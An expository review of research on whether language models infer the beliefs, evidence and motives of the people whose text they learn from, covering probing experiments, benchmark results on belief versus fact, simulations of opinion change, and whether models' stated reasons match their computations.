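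Andreas tested whether a network trained only on text can infer what kind of author wrote it, using an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another set, and the rest believed everything in both, contradictions included. Each of 10,000 articles listed ten propositions its author believed, without identifying the author. Andreas trained a small network to predict the articles, and from its internal state at the fifth token he could identify the type of author for 98% of new articles. If the two sets don't overlap and each proposition counts as one token, that is about the best any method could do, because one in sixteen authors who believe everything will happen to pick their first five propositions from a single set and so look like someone who believes only that set. He could also control what the network wrote. When he started it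 with the average internal state from articles by the first type of author, 89% of its output fitted that type.

The encyclopedia as a whole was incoherent, but the network learned to imitate each kind of author coherently. A model trained on contradictory text can therefore still keep track of who believes what. Andreas concludes that it makes little sense to ask what such a model itself believes, since the beliefs belong to whichever writer it is imitating. But the hidden cause in this experiment was *what* the authors believed. They had no reasons for their beliefs, so the network could not have learned any.

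The same limit applies to an older study that Andreas discusses, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. A single number inside the network predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, although it was trained without star ratings. Fixing that number at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. Reviews by a delighted customer and by a friend of the manufacturer would presumably both raise the number, because both writers go on to praise the product.

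Andreas grants that models may infer the wrong hidden variables, partly because the text doesn't determine the right ones. He suggests adding a small number of documents labelled with their authors' beliefs and goals, because a few dozen labelled examples dramatically improved results in research on learning grammar from raw text. His evidence comes from models no newer than GPT-3 and its immediate successors, and he says it covers narrow slices of belief and desire.

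The linguist Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, accepts that a model could match human text without reproducing the process behind it, but says it would be "shocking" if models as good as today's had not picked up important aspects of that process. He thinks this is bad news because what goes on in people's heads includes stereotypes and misinformation as well as grammar and common sense, and prediction gives a model no basis for telling them apart. In his example, a nurse works in healthcare by definition, is likely to wear blue at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. All three are statistically true, but it would be wrong to rely on the last one to guess which guest at a party is the nurse.

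"Shocking" expresses an expectation, and Resnik offers the essay to provoke debate. His two claims are also in tension. People know the difference between a definition and a stereotype, and that knowledge affects what they write. They write about male nurses without any sense of contradiction, but would struggle to make sense of a nurse who had never had anything to do with healthcare. By Resnik's own reasoning, a good model should learn this difference. He allows that a model can describe it when asked, but denies that the description must match the rest of the model's behaviour. He cites a study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models described African Americans positively but were prejudiced against text written in their dialect.

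### Hidden states in small networks

None of this shows how close a network trained on prediction comes to the best possible inference about a hidden cause. To measure that, researchers need data whose hidden causes they know exactly, which rules out human writing. For *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) therefore generated data with hidden Markov models, which are simple random machines that move between a few hidden states and emit a symbol with each move. An observer sees only the symbols and has to infer the state.

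One of the machines they describe repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. Suppose an observer joins at an unknown point and sees a 0. It is the fixed 0 with probability 2/3 and a random bit with probability 1/3, since a random bit is 0 only half the time. If a 1 comes next, the observer knows the 0 was the fixed one, because a random bit would have been followed by another 0. The rule for such updates is

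η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**).

Here η is the list of the observer's probabilities for the hidden states, and T(x) is a table of how likely the machine is to move from each state to each other state while emitting symbol x. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The formula applies Bayes' rule once per symbol.

Two observers can have different beliefs about the hidden state and still make the same forecast for the next symbol. After "01", the next symbol is the random bit, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. After "10", they are also equally likely, but because the observer can't tell whether the 0 was fixed or random. The difference matters one step later, because an observer who has seen "01" already knows that the symbol after next will be 0. A network that discarded this distinction would make worse predictions later on, so training only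 on next-symbol prediction still favors keeping track of more than the next symbol's probabilities.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from two other machines. They calculated the ideal observer's beliefs after every possible sequence and looked for them in the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer. For a machine with three hidden states, the ideal beliefs form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. A linear formula recovered the same fractal from the 64 numbers in the network's last layer. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It still appeared when the researchers fitted the formula to a fifth of the data and checked it on the rest, but it disappeared when they shuffled which beliefs went with which sequences.

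The paper's second machine provides better evidence than the three-state machine that produced the fractal. In the three-state machine, the ideal forecast for the next symbol determines the ideal beliefs, so a network that stored only its forecasts would also produce the fractal. The second machine emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether those two match. Many of its 36 belief states share the same forecast, but the network kept distinctions between them that it didn't yet need to forecast the next symbol. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and only weakly matched distances between the forecasts (R² = 0.31).

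Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many different machines could have produced each of their data sets, so their result doesn't refute the argument that training can't force a model to find the true hidden cause. They explain their success by the fact that every such process has one minimal description, which distinguishes two histories only if they lead to different futures. A network should find that description. If the actual machine contains further distinctions that never affect the symbols, the network can't learn them. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion of the worked example, including its limits.

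They also acknowledge that they tested only machines with three to five states and two or three symbols. A language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens, and the beliefs needed to predict human writing perfectly would not fit in its residual stream. A large model would have to compress them, and nobody knows what it would discard. They did not check whether the networks used the beliefs they contained.

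### Larger models and interacting agents

Later experiments have addressed some of these gaps. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six ordinary open models, with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, sequences of 20,000 letters ("F Q V F Q ...") generated by 40 hidden Markov models. The researchers designed 30 of the 40 for the study, so the language models were unlikely to have seen those in training. The language models had to work out from the prompt alone how the letters were produced and which hidden state the generating model was in.

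A linear probe recovered the ideal beliefs with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the machine. Balcells and colleagues then replaced the internal numbers that encoded one belief with those for another. When they did this in the later layers, the model predicted the letters that fitted the new belief. Inserting an unrelated belief had no such effect. This experiment tested whether the model uses the encoded beliefs, which the 2024 study did not do, but part of the effect could come from changing the next-letter forecast contained in the belief.

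The models' predictions were less impressive than their internal states. Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model, typically predicted about as accurately as a rule that looks only at the last three to five letters, and the researchers found signs that its layers contained more useful information than its output reflected. Predictions also took 5,000 to 10,000 letters to level off, and no writer supplies that many observations of how they respond to refutations. But a model has already learned a lot about people before it reads a new author, whereas here it had to learn the process from nothing. The researchers chose machines whose output the models could predict well and don't claim that the results hold for other machines. They did not test human text.

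People's beliefs also depend on one another, as a patient's do on a doctor's. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on the joint output of two random machines, each taking the other's output as input. The networks represented each machine's hidden state separately, and a linear probe could read both almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). The researchers could also change what a network represented about one machine without changing what it represented about the other, although this did not work for every pair they tried. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) had already described such separate representations for hidden processes that don't affect each other.

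Representing two machines separately takes fewer dimensions than representing them jointly. If one machine has 10 states and the other has 10 combinations of state and last output, a joint representation needs up to 10 × 10 − 1 = 99 dimensions, while two separate ones need 9 + 9 = 18. The saving grows quickly as more agents are added, so representing people separately would help a network with limited capacity. However, the saving can disappear when the data record behaviour only coarsely, as written text does with what people say and do to each other.

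Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any two streams of data can be described as the output of two agents responding to each other, even if no agents were involved. So if a network represents its data as two interacting agents, that representation is a compact way to predict the data, but it may or may not reflect how the data were produced.

### Why motives are harder to recover than evidence

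The hidden states in these experiments are facts about a machine. A motive is harder to infer because its effect on behaviour depends on a second hidden thing, namely how the person reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied what follows from this. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value the person places on each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. What the person does in every possible situation is the policy π, so

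p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who wants to infer a person's reward function R and already knows their policy π completely, so watching for longer would add nothing. Even then, any reward function fits any policy, because the planner, which turns a reward function into a policy, could be one that ignores R and always produces π.

The paper's main result is that preferring simpler explanations, the usual way to rule out planners that seem contrived, doesn't rule out this one. Suppose the antibiotic seller wants profit and pursues it with ordinary competence. At least three other accounts predict the same behaviour. In the first, he wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. In the second, he values each thing he does for its own sake. Both are at least about as simple as the sensible account, and probably simpler, because they don't have to describe his biases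 separately from his goals. In the third, he wants to lose money and gets everything exactly backwards. This is barely more complicated than the sensible account, since it only adds a minus sign in front of both the goal and the planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. That length depends on the programming language, so they have to assume a reasonable one. Their argument that the sensible account is more complicated than its rivals is mostly informal. It relies on how much detail is needed to specify human biases and how often people disagree about what is rational. Their point about the reversed account does not depend on this informal argument.

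People often attribute motives to each other and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how sensibly they act, which they could not have learned from observing behaviour alone. Unlike the observer in the theorem, a language model could learn these assumptions from novels, court reports and gossip, where people explain one another's conduct. It could then conclude, as people do, that the seller wants money. But it would be assuming that people's explanations are right, which behaviour can't confirm. People can agree on an explanation and still be wrong, as Nisbett and Wilson's students were about which passage in a novel had moved them.

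Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about preferences, and they don't compare motives with evidence, but evidence seems easier to infer. A treatment study, unlike a motive, exists outside anyone's head. It has a date and a result, other people describe it, and its contents limit what a sensible reader could conclude from it. If doctors with different interests all change their minds in the year after it appears, the study is a much better explanation than a motive they all acquired at the same time. A model can learn this pattern from text in which nobody says what persuaded them.

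This advantage is a matter of degree, because some evidence is private, such as findings from a patient whom only one doctor examined, and some interests are public, such as a shareholding. But knowing that a seller has a financial interest does not establish that it caused his belief, and timing helps less here than it does with evidence. Marshall's income came too late to have caused his belief, but a seller's interest in his stock usually lasts as long as his opinion does, so his opinion can't be compared before and after he acquired the interest.

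## Whether models can predict how people form and change beliefs

A model that has learned why people hold their beliefs should be able to predict, for instance, who will drop a belief after reading an argument against it. Several groups of researchers have tested this by comparing models' forecasts with what real people said. To make such forecasts, a model has to separate what a person believes from what is true. Otherwise it could not predict that most doctors in 1980 blamed ulcers on stress.

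### Telling what someone believes from what is true

*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 24 models on KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), a benchmark of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. In one task, a user writes "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes, whether or not X is true. GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2% of the time when X was true but only 64.4% of the time when it was false. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models tended to correct the user's facts instead of acknowledging the belief.

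Nature Asia's press summary of the paper (2025) counts GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and everything after it as "newer" models, though the ones tested are old by now. On average, these newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. When the question was about someone else ("Mary believes that..."), their accuracy fell by only 1.6%. If they had been unable to represent false beliefs at all, they would have done just as badly with Mary's. An earlier version of the study, *Belief in the Machine* (2024), also found a difference, with scores of 80.7% for other people's beliefs and 54.4% for the user's own.

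Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, attribute the failure to "task confusion", in which the model checks whether a statement is true when asked whether the user believes it. They tested ten models with publicly available parameters on KaBLE's 1,000 statements in 18 phrasings. When the phrasing was "I believe", average accuracy was 28 percentage points lower on false statements than on true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" accuracy was 14 points higher on false statements. This reversal fits their explanation, because a model that checks the facts may wrongly answer that the user doesn't doubt a true statement.

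Models answered correctly for 25.1% of false statements when they checked the facts in their chain of thought, and for 75.8% when they didn't. The same prompts might encourage both fact-checking and wrong answers, so Nguyen and Salim also varied the instructions to test whether fact-checking caused the errors. For four phrasings, including "I believe" and "I am certain", accuracy on false statements rose from 48.3% to 80.7% when they told the models not to check facts, and fell to 37.2% when they told the models to check them.

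However, the correct answer in this task is always yes, so the instruction would also have raised scores if it had only made the models more agreeable. Nguyen and Salim suggest that future tests include questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", which would help to rule this out. They checked for it in another experiment, in which they weakened each model's attention (how a transformer draws on earlier words) to the statement while it wrote its answer. Llama 3.1 8B then acknowledged 71% of false beliefs, up from 59%. It still did almost as well as before when asked whether the false statements were true, so it had not just become more likely to say yes. But the other nine models improved little or not at all, and Nguyen and Salim tested none of the leading companies' closed models.

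KaBLE states each belief outright. To predict an unstated belief, a model has to infer it from what the person has seen or heard. Psychologists test this with the false belief task, in which John puts a book in a box and somebody moves it to a basket. If John was out of the room during the move, he should still believe that the book is in the box. To predict this, the model has to use an evidential cause, what John saw, and ignore the book's actual location.

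Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 192 such passages to 41 open models and compared the probabilities each model assigned to "box" and "basket" as the next word. In only 14 models did these probabilities reliably depend on whether John had been present. The best models were right 74.5% of the time and the average was 56.4%, compared with about 82.7% for people. These were small models from older families, and each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain in accuracy of about eight percentage points, so larger models would probably do better.

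Trott and colleagues also found that both models and people were more likely to attribute a false belief to John when the passage ended with "John thinks the book is in the..." than when it ended with "John looks for the book in the...". The size of this effect of wording in people fell within the range for models, so text alone may be enough to produce it. What John had seen affected people much more than it affected any of the models.

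### What an assertion implies about the speaker's evidence

John's beliefs follow directly from what he saw. In other cases, a model has to infer a person's evidence and beliefs from what they say. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942 that nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves may be true. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, or as having grounds for it. To understand why the sentence is odd, a model therefore has to connect what someone says to what they believe, and perhaps to their evidence.

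In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open models and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. The models judged whether statements by an invented speaker, Robin, made sense. Overall, they accepted sentences like Moore's less often than ordinary ones ("The side gate is closed, but that's okay") and more often than contradictions ("The side gate is closed, but it isn't"). People rank the three kinds of sentence in the same order. Rewording the sentences made little difference.

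In one version of the situation, a teacher asked Robin to read a sentence from her worksheet aloud and add a comment. Robin read "The side gate is closed" and added "but I don't believe that". This change raised acceptance by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't. Acceptance rose much less for "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which Robin had not read from the worksheet. So for most of the models, acceptance depended on whether she was vouching for the words or only reading them.

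Zheng and colleagues then described 12 situations that separate the facts, Robin's evidence, what she believes and what she is doing. In one, she has checked that something is true, but a feeling makes her believe the opposite. For example, she might have seen the safety inspection of a glass walkway and still expect it to break. She will say that the walkway is safe if people assert what their evidence supports, and that it isn't if they assert what they believe. Nearly all the models rated the statement that matches her belief as something she might say, and three of the four model families followed the rule "assert what you believe" more closely than "assert what you have evidence for". These models therefore predict that a motivational cause, in this case fear, can lead a person to say something that her evidence contradicts.

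They did much less well in the other direction, when Zheng and colleagues told them what Robin had said and asked which situation she was in. A listener can work this out by Bayes' rule:

L(s|u) ∝ P(s) · S(u|s)

Here S(u|s) is how likely a speaker in situation s is to say u, P(s) is how common the situation is, and L(s|u) is how likely the situation is once the listener has heard u. If a speaker in situation s would never say u, then S(u|s) is zero, and the listener should rule that situation out however common it is. When the models reasoned first, they still considered between 27% and 58% of the situations that their own answers as speaker had excluded, depending on the model family. Without reasoning, they considered between 2% and 34%.

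The models' written reasoning suggests why. When they saw Robin's sentence without context, they rejected it in 70% of their chains of thought by citing a rule about assertion or naming Moore's paradox. In the chains that Zheng and colleagues analysed, the models never reasoned from Robin's evidence and belief to what she could assert. The researchers conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers.

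The result is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, chains of thought don't always reflect how a model reached its answer, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. Second, according to the philosophical account they use, the woman on the walkway *can* sensibly say "It's safe, but I don't believe it is". The models that accepted this as an explanation were therefore right, and their mistake was in predicting what she would say. Zheng and colleagues compare each model's answers as a listener with its own answers as a speaker, not with people's answers, so people may be inconsistent in the same way. But the inconsistency still matters for learning reasons from text, because a model reading a brochure has to infer the seller's evidence or interests from the words alone.

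### Predicting one belief from others

Researchers usually have records of what real people said but not of what led them to say it. In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) used votes from Debate.org, a website where users argued about topics from euthanasia to chess and stated personal details such as age, income and religion. They gave nine open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters a user's personal details, earlier votes, both, or neither, and asked whether the user would agree with a new statement. The models had to predict nearly 27,000 votes cast by 5,775 users.

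The table gives average macro F1 scores, which weight performance on agreement and disagreement equally. Random guessing scores about 50.

| Information about the user | All subjects | Religion | Politics | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 50.0 | 50.1 | 46.4 |
| Personal details | 56.0 | 63.1 | 57.5 | 48.4 |
| Earlier votes | 56.5 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 52.3 |
| Both | 57.8 | 65.7 | 58.5 | 51.8 |

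Earlier votes were slightly more useful overall, but personal details were slightly more useful for religion and politics. The best model, Microsoft's Phi-4, scored 63.5 when given both. This is a modest result, but Malone and colleagues did not test how well people would do with the same information. They also note that users' votes may not reflect what they really believed.

Malone and colleagues suggest that opinions on sports or entertainment come from personal experience, while opinions on politics and religion are more closely tied to group membership. This is plausible, but the scores can't establish it. Suppose people on low incomes vote for a higher minimum wage more often than people on high incomes. They might do so because they would benefit, because their friends do, or because they know from experience what it is like to live on the current one, which is evidence about whether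 to raise it. A model can use income to predict the vote in all three cases without having learned which reason is the true one.

The same problem arises when a model predicts one belief from another. Suppose 80% of people who distrust drug companies reject the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, compared with 20% of everyone else. Their distrust may lead them to reject it, because drug companies sell antibiotics, or they may have picked up both opinions from the same website. The forecast for a new person who distrusts drug companies is the same under either explanation.

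The forecasts differ only when something changes. If a company opens its records and wins over a sceptic, the first explanation implies that his chance of rejecting the bacterial account should fall from 80% towards 20%. The second implies that it should stay at 80%, because his opinion of the company never affected it. Malone and colleagues ordered each user's votes by time, but used them to predict opinions on new statements, not changes of opinion on old ones. Their study therefore tests whether a model can predict which beliefs go together. It can't show whether the model has learned why they do, for the same reason that a hidden cause is hard to identify from text.

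One of their example prompts describes a 23-year-old agnostic who had agreed that people should rely more on logic than on faith. The model predicted that he would reject the statement that only a God can explain the creation of the universe. It explained that he preferred logic and was an atheist, although he had called himself an agnostic. The prediction is sensible, but the explanation only restates his other opinions. It includes nothing that might have led him to them, such as an argument he had read or how his parents raised him.

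### Predicting how arguments change people's minds

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied actual changes of opinion. They recruited 430 people in the UK and analysed the answers of the 391 who finished on time, a group representative of the population by age, gender and ethnicity. The survey covered universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from −2 to 2, read three comments from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds, and then rated the statement again. They also ranked the comments by how convincing they were.

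Pohl and colleagues then had six models simulate each participant individually. The prompt contained the participant's first rating, familiarity with the subject, personal details and answers to a short personality test, along with the comments that the participant had read. The model had to predict the second rating. For n predictions, the average size of its errors is

(1/n) Σ |aᵢ − mᵢ|,

where aᵢ is the participant's rating after reading the comments and mᵢ is the model's prediction.

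| Model | Average difference (person minus model) | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Only Llama's predictions were systematically too high or too low by the statistical standard that Pohl and colleagues had set. A model that meets this standard can still make large errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average. GPT-5-Mini, for example, had the smallest average difference but the second-largest errors.

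To judge the errors, one needs to know how well a much simpler method would do. The obvious one is to predict that nobody changes their mind. Its average error is

(1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|,

where bᵢ is the rating before reading, so it equals the average distance that people moved. The main text of the paper does not compare the models with this forecast or give the average distance as a number. It says only that people moved slightly less on average than the models did, and that the standard deviation of the distances was 0.87.

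These figures don't show whether the models beat a forecast that nobody changes their mind. If 60% of people didn't move, 25% moved by one point, 10% by two, 4% by three and 1% by four, the standard deviation would be 0.89 and the forecast's error would be 0.61, which is better than all six models. If 40% didn't move, 40% moved by one point, 15% by two and 5% by three, the standard deviation would be 0.85 and the error would also be 0.85, which is worse than five of the six. Both distributions are invented, but they show that a model with an error of 0.64 may or may not have learned anything about how people respond to arguments. Pohl and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can calculate the forecast's actual error.

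The models predicted that people would change their minds more often than they did, but the changes they predicted were smaller than the real ones. Most of the models also predicted too many neutral answers and too few strong ones. The wording of the statement affected some models' predictions in a way that it didn't affect people's answers. Gemini predicted that participants' support for a basic income would fall by an average of 0.54 points when the statement was in favour of it, but by only 0.05 when the statement was against it. Their support actually fell by 0.43 and 0.36 points respectively.

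The models also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. Pohl and colleagues compared each participant's ranking of the comments with the model's ranking for that participant, on a scale where 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relation. Average agreement was between −0.04 and 0.02 for all six models. This comparison comes closer than the ratings to testing whether a model knows why people changed their minds, because a comment they found convincing is a likely evidential cause of the change.

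But the participants also disagreed with each other. Some ranked first a comment that others ranked last, whereas each model gave much the same ranking whoever it was simulating. The result shows that the models can't predict which comments particular people find convincing, but if people differ this much, even an excellent judge of arguments who knew only their age and personality would predict poorly.

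The models failed most when Pohl and colleagues withheld the participants' first ratings and had the models guess them. All six models' guesses were distributed differently from the real ratings, again with too few strong opinions. When the models then predicted the second ratings from their own guesses, all six were systematically wrong. Researchers who simulate online debates often let the simulated people respond to each other for many rounds, and Pohl and colleagues warn that the errors could grow with each round.

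### Whether simulated people conform too much

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) studied how other people's opinions influence beliefs. In the original experiment, participants rated a true or false statement from 0 to 4, saw how others had responded, and could then change their rating. Afterwards they chose whose responses to see in later rounds. Proma and colleagues used 12 open models to simulate 341 of these participants on statements about immigration and about oil and fuel, based on their personal details and a personality test.

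The models again did badly at guessing people's first ratings. The highest correlation between a model's guesses and the participants' ratings was 0.31. Proma and colleagues also split the participants at random into two halves to find out how much two groups of people differ by chance. The distance between the two halves' distributions of ratings was 0.064, while the distance between any model's distribution and the participants' was at least 0.28.

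They measured social influence as the correlation between how far a person's first rating was from the average opinion of the others and how far the person then moved. A correlation of 1 would mean that people who started further from the others always moved further towards them. The correlation was about 0.32 for the participants. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, reaching up to 0.55, although three of these differences could be due to chance. The exception, Qwen3 4B, showed no influence.

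One weakness of this measure is that the first rating appears in both differences, so any randomness in it produces a positive correlation even if nobody pays attention to anyone else. Someone who picks 4 by accident is likely to be above the average and also likely to pick a lower number the second time. Proma and colleagues ran the models at a setting that makes their answers more random, which could account for part of the gap. The models also started from their own poor guesses, and Pohl and colleagues' results suggest that predictions made from such guesses are unreliable.

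However, other evidence also makes it likely that models underestimate how often people ignore what they read. On average, the models in Proma and colleagues' study changed their ratings more than people did. Pohl and colleagues gave models the real starting points and also found that the models changed too often. They cite an experiment by Rieger and Roesler in which simulated people followed advice far more readily than real people did.

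The models did better at predicting whose responses a participant would want to see more of. But the gap between their own simulated opinion and the opinions of the people they chose was larger than the same gap for participants. A model may therefore have learned which responses are popular without learning that people prefer those who agree with them.

### The reasons that models give on people's behalf

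A model that predicts badly could still have learned what reasons people have or give. Pohl and colleagues collected data that could test this. They asked participants why they had changed or kept their opinion on each subject, and had each model write a reason in the participant's voice. They analysed the results only briefly, noting that the models' reasons tended to be longer and more detailed than the participants'. They did not report how often a model gave the same reason as the person it was simulating.

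Such a comparison would show whether a model can predict the reasons people give, but not whether it can predict what actually changed their minds. The students who changed their minds about school busing would have given sincere reasons that left out the discussion that persuaded them. A model that gave the same reasons would still be wrong about the cause. To detect this error, a researcher would again have to control the cause, for example by randomly choosing who takes part in the discussion.

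Motivational causes could be tested in a similar way. Proma and colleagues mention three studies that gave models personas with particular motivations and then had them evaluate information, summarise it or form opinions. The results depended on the persona, which shows that a model responds to a described interest, but it could just be acting out a stereotype. Kunda's caffeine experiment suggests a stricter test, in which a model would have to predict both that women who drank a lot of coffee had doubts and that men showed no such pattern. A model that had learned only that people defend their habits might predict the same doubts in men.

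### Whether chat training or the personas are to blame

The models may have learned more about people than these experiments show. Developers train chat models to be helpful and agreeable, which could make them too neutral and too easy to persuade when they simulate someone else. A prompt that describes a person by age, job and personality may also bring out a stereotype that the model would not otherwise rely on. The KaBLE results give this possibility some support, since one instruction removed much of a failure that had looked like missing knowledge.

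Pohl and colleagues tested parts of it with 18 further models. For the Olmo 3 family, they compared versions saved at different points in the training that follows pretraining, and the later versions were not consistently better or worse at simulating people. Trott and colleagues likewise found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, did not predict how well models did on the false belief task. These results make it unlikely that chat training explains most of the errors. Chat training could still cause a particular bias, such as too many neutral answers, because both results concern overall accuracy.

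Size mattered more. Within the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, larger models generally made smaller errors, as we would expect if the smaller ones lacked some knowledge or ability. Size had no consistent relation to whether a model's predictions were too high or too low on average. These results cover models from mid-2026 or earlier, and the newest models may do better.

The personas seem to have had little effect on accuracy. When Pohl and colleagues removed the personal details, the personality test or both for three models, the predictions did not become consistently better or worse. This makes sense, because almost none of these details predicted how the participants changed their minds. It also partly explains why the models failed to guess first ratings. Nobody could work out what a particular 40-year-old thinks of penalty shootouts from her job and how agreeable she is, so a wrong guess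 about her is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

That excuse doesn't apply to the overall distribution of opinions, because a model could predict how many Britons strongly dislike penalty shootouts without being able to predict which ones do. But the researchers' way of asking may have hidden this ability. If a model gives its single best guess for each person, it will choose a moderate answer whenever that person's answer is uncertain, so its guesses will include fewer strong opinions than people actually hold. Asking the model what share of people would choose each answer would avoid this problem.

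The same explanation does not account for the excessive changes. When people are most likely to keep their opinion after reading three comments, a forecaster who is unsure about someone should guess that their opinion will stay the same. Cautious guesses would produce too few changes, but the models produced too many. Pohl and colleagues suspect that models tend to take an action when a prompt mentions that they can, so a question about updating an opinion leads them to update it. They did not test this, but could easily do so by asking only for the person's final opinion.

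More information about a person would probably help too. Proma and colleagues describe a study in which Park and colleagues used long interviews to simulate about 1,000 people. The simulations reproduced people's answers almost as accurately as the people themselves did when they answered again two weeks later. In an interview, people can explain how they came to their views, so a model has to infer less. But interviews contain only the causes that people know about and are willing to mention, and a model can reproduce someone's present opinions without knowing what would change them.

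## Whether a model's answer depends on the reasons it gives

A model may give reasons that played no part in its answer, just as people have explained why they chose photographs they had not actually chosen. This is easier to test in models than in people, because a researcher can delete a reason from the input, run the same model thirty more times and count how often the answer changes.

### Having a reason and believing for that reason

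The treatment studies give the antibiotic seller a good reason for his belief, but if he holds the belief only because of his profits, he does not base it on the studies. On a common philosophical account, a person bases a belief on a reason when the reason helps produce or sustain the belief, and does so because the person takes it to support the belief. The last condition excludes accidental causes. If a confusing study leads a doctor to phone a colleague, who persuades her with different evidence, the study helped cause her belief but is not her reason for it.

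The usual test is counterfactual: take the reason away, keep everything else the same and see whether the belief changes. For a model whose answers vary from run to run, the effect of a reason r is

Pr(answer | input with r) − Pr(answer | input without r).

This test can miss a reason when a belief has two and either would be enough. Imagine a doctor who relies both on the 1994 consensus statement and on her own records of patients whose ulcers came back only when the bacteria did. She would keep her belief if the panel withdrew its statement or if her records turned out to be worthless, but not if both happened. Because neither removal alone changes her belief, the test would count neither as a reason for it. Researchers therefore have to remove reasons in combination as well as singly, but ten reasons can be removed in 1,023 different ways.

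### Answers that a model gives at once

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. When a user asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, whether the theorem is false, it answered "No" without writing any reasoning. The proof is more than a hundred pages long, and the model almost certainly did not evaluate it before answering.

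More plausibly, the answer came from the many people who have written that the theorem is true. Fine-tuning for truthfulness teaches a model to favour sources that resemble those behind truthful answers. The model then combines what many people wrote, giving more weight to relevant and reliable-looking texts, somewhat like averaging many forecasts. The result can be more accurate than most individuals, but it is wrong when nearly everyone makes the same mistake, as most doctors once did about ulcers.

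Most people who can state Fermat's Last Theorem haven't read its proof. They rely on mathematicians' testimony, which is evidence, and a model may rely on it too. But people can reconsider when they learn of a problem. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but it had a gap, which he and Richard Taylor repaired the next year. Anyone who heard about the gap before then had a reason to suspend judgment. A model relies on testimony in the same sense only if learning of such a problem would also affect its answer.

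This account is partly speculative, because nobody fully understands how models answer questions. A model might recognise a true claim immediately, as experts sometimes do. It can also do some reasoning internally before it writes anything. For example, GPT-4 could often work out which of two famous people was born first, though it struggled when the years were close. Training might also combine scattered facts into a conclusion that none of the training texts contains. This seems unlikely for a complex scientific question, since models trained on "A is B" often failed to infer even "B is A".

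If a model says that a theorem is true and the user then asks why, the model may give a good explanation. That explanation is an after-the-fact justification, because it did not exist when the model answered. Reasoning that the model writes before its answer is more likely to be a cause of the answer, because it becomes part of the input the model uses to produce the answer. But the order alone doesn't guarantee that the reasoning affected the answer.

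### An explanation learned separately from the skill

The best-understood example of a model's explanation not matching its computation is two-digit addition. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, added 36 and 59, and found two parallel routes. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other worked out the last digit, using a sort of memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When a user asked how it had got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

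The researchers confirmed that the table affects the model's output by changing an entry during another task. The model was predicting the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. That year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, so the entry for 6 and 9 was active again. When the researchers replaced it with the entry for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

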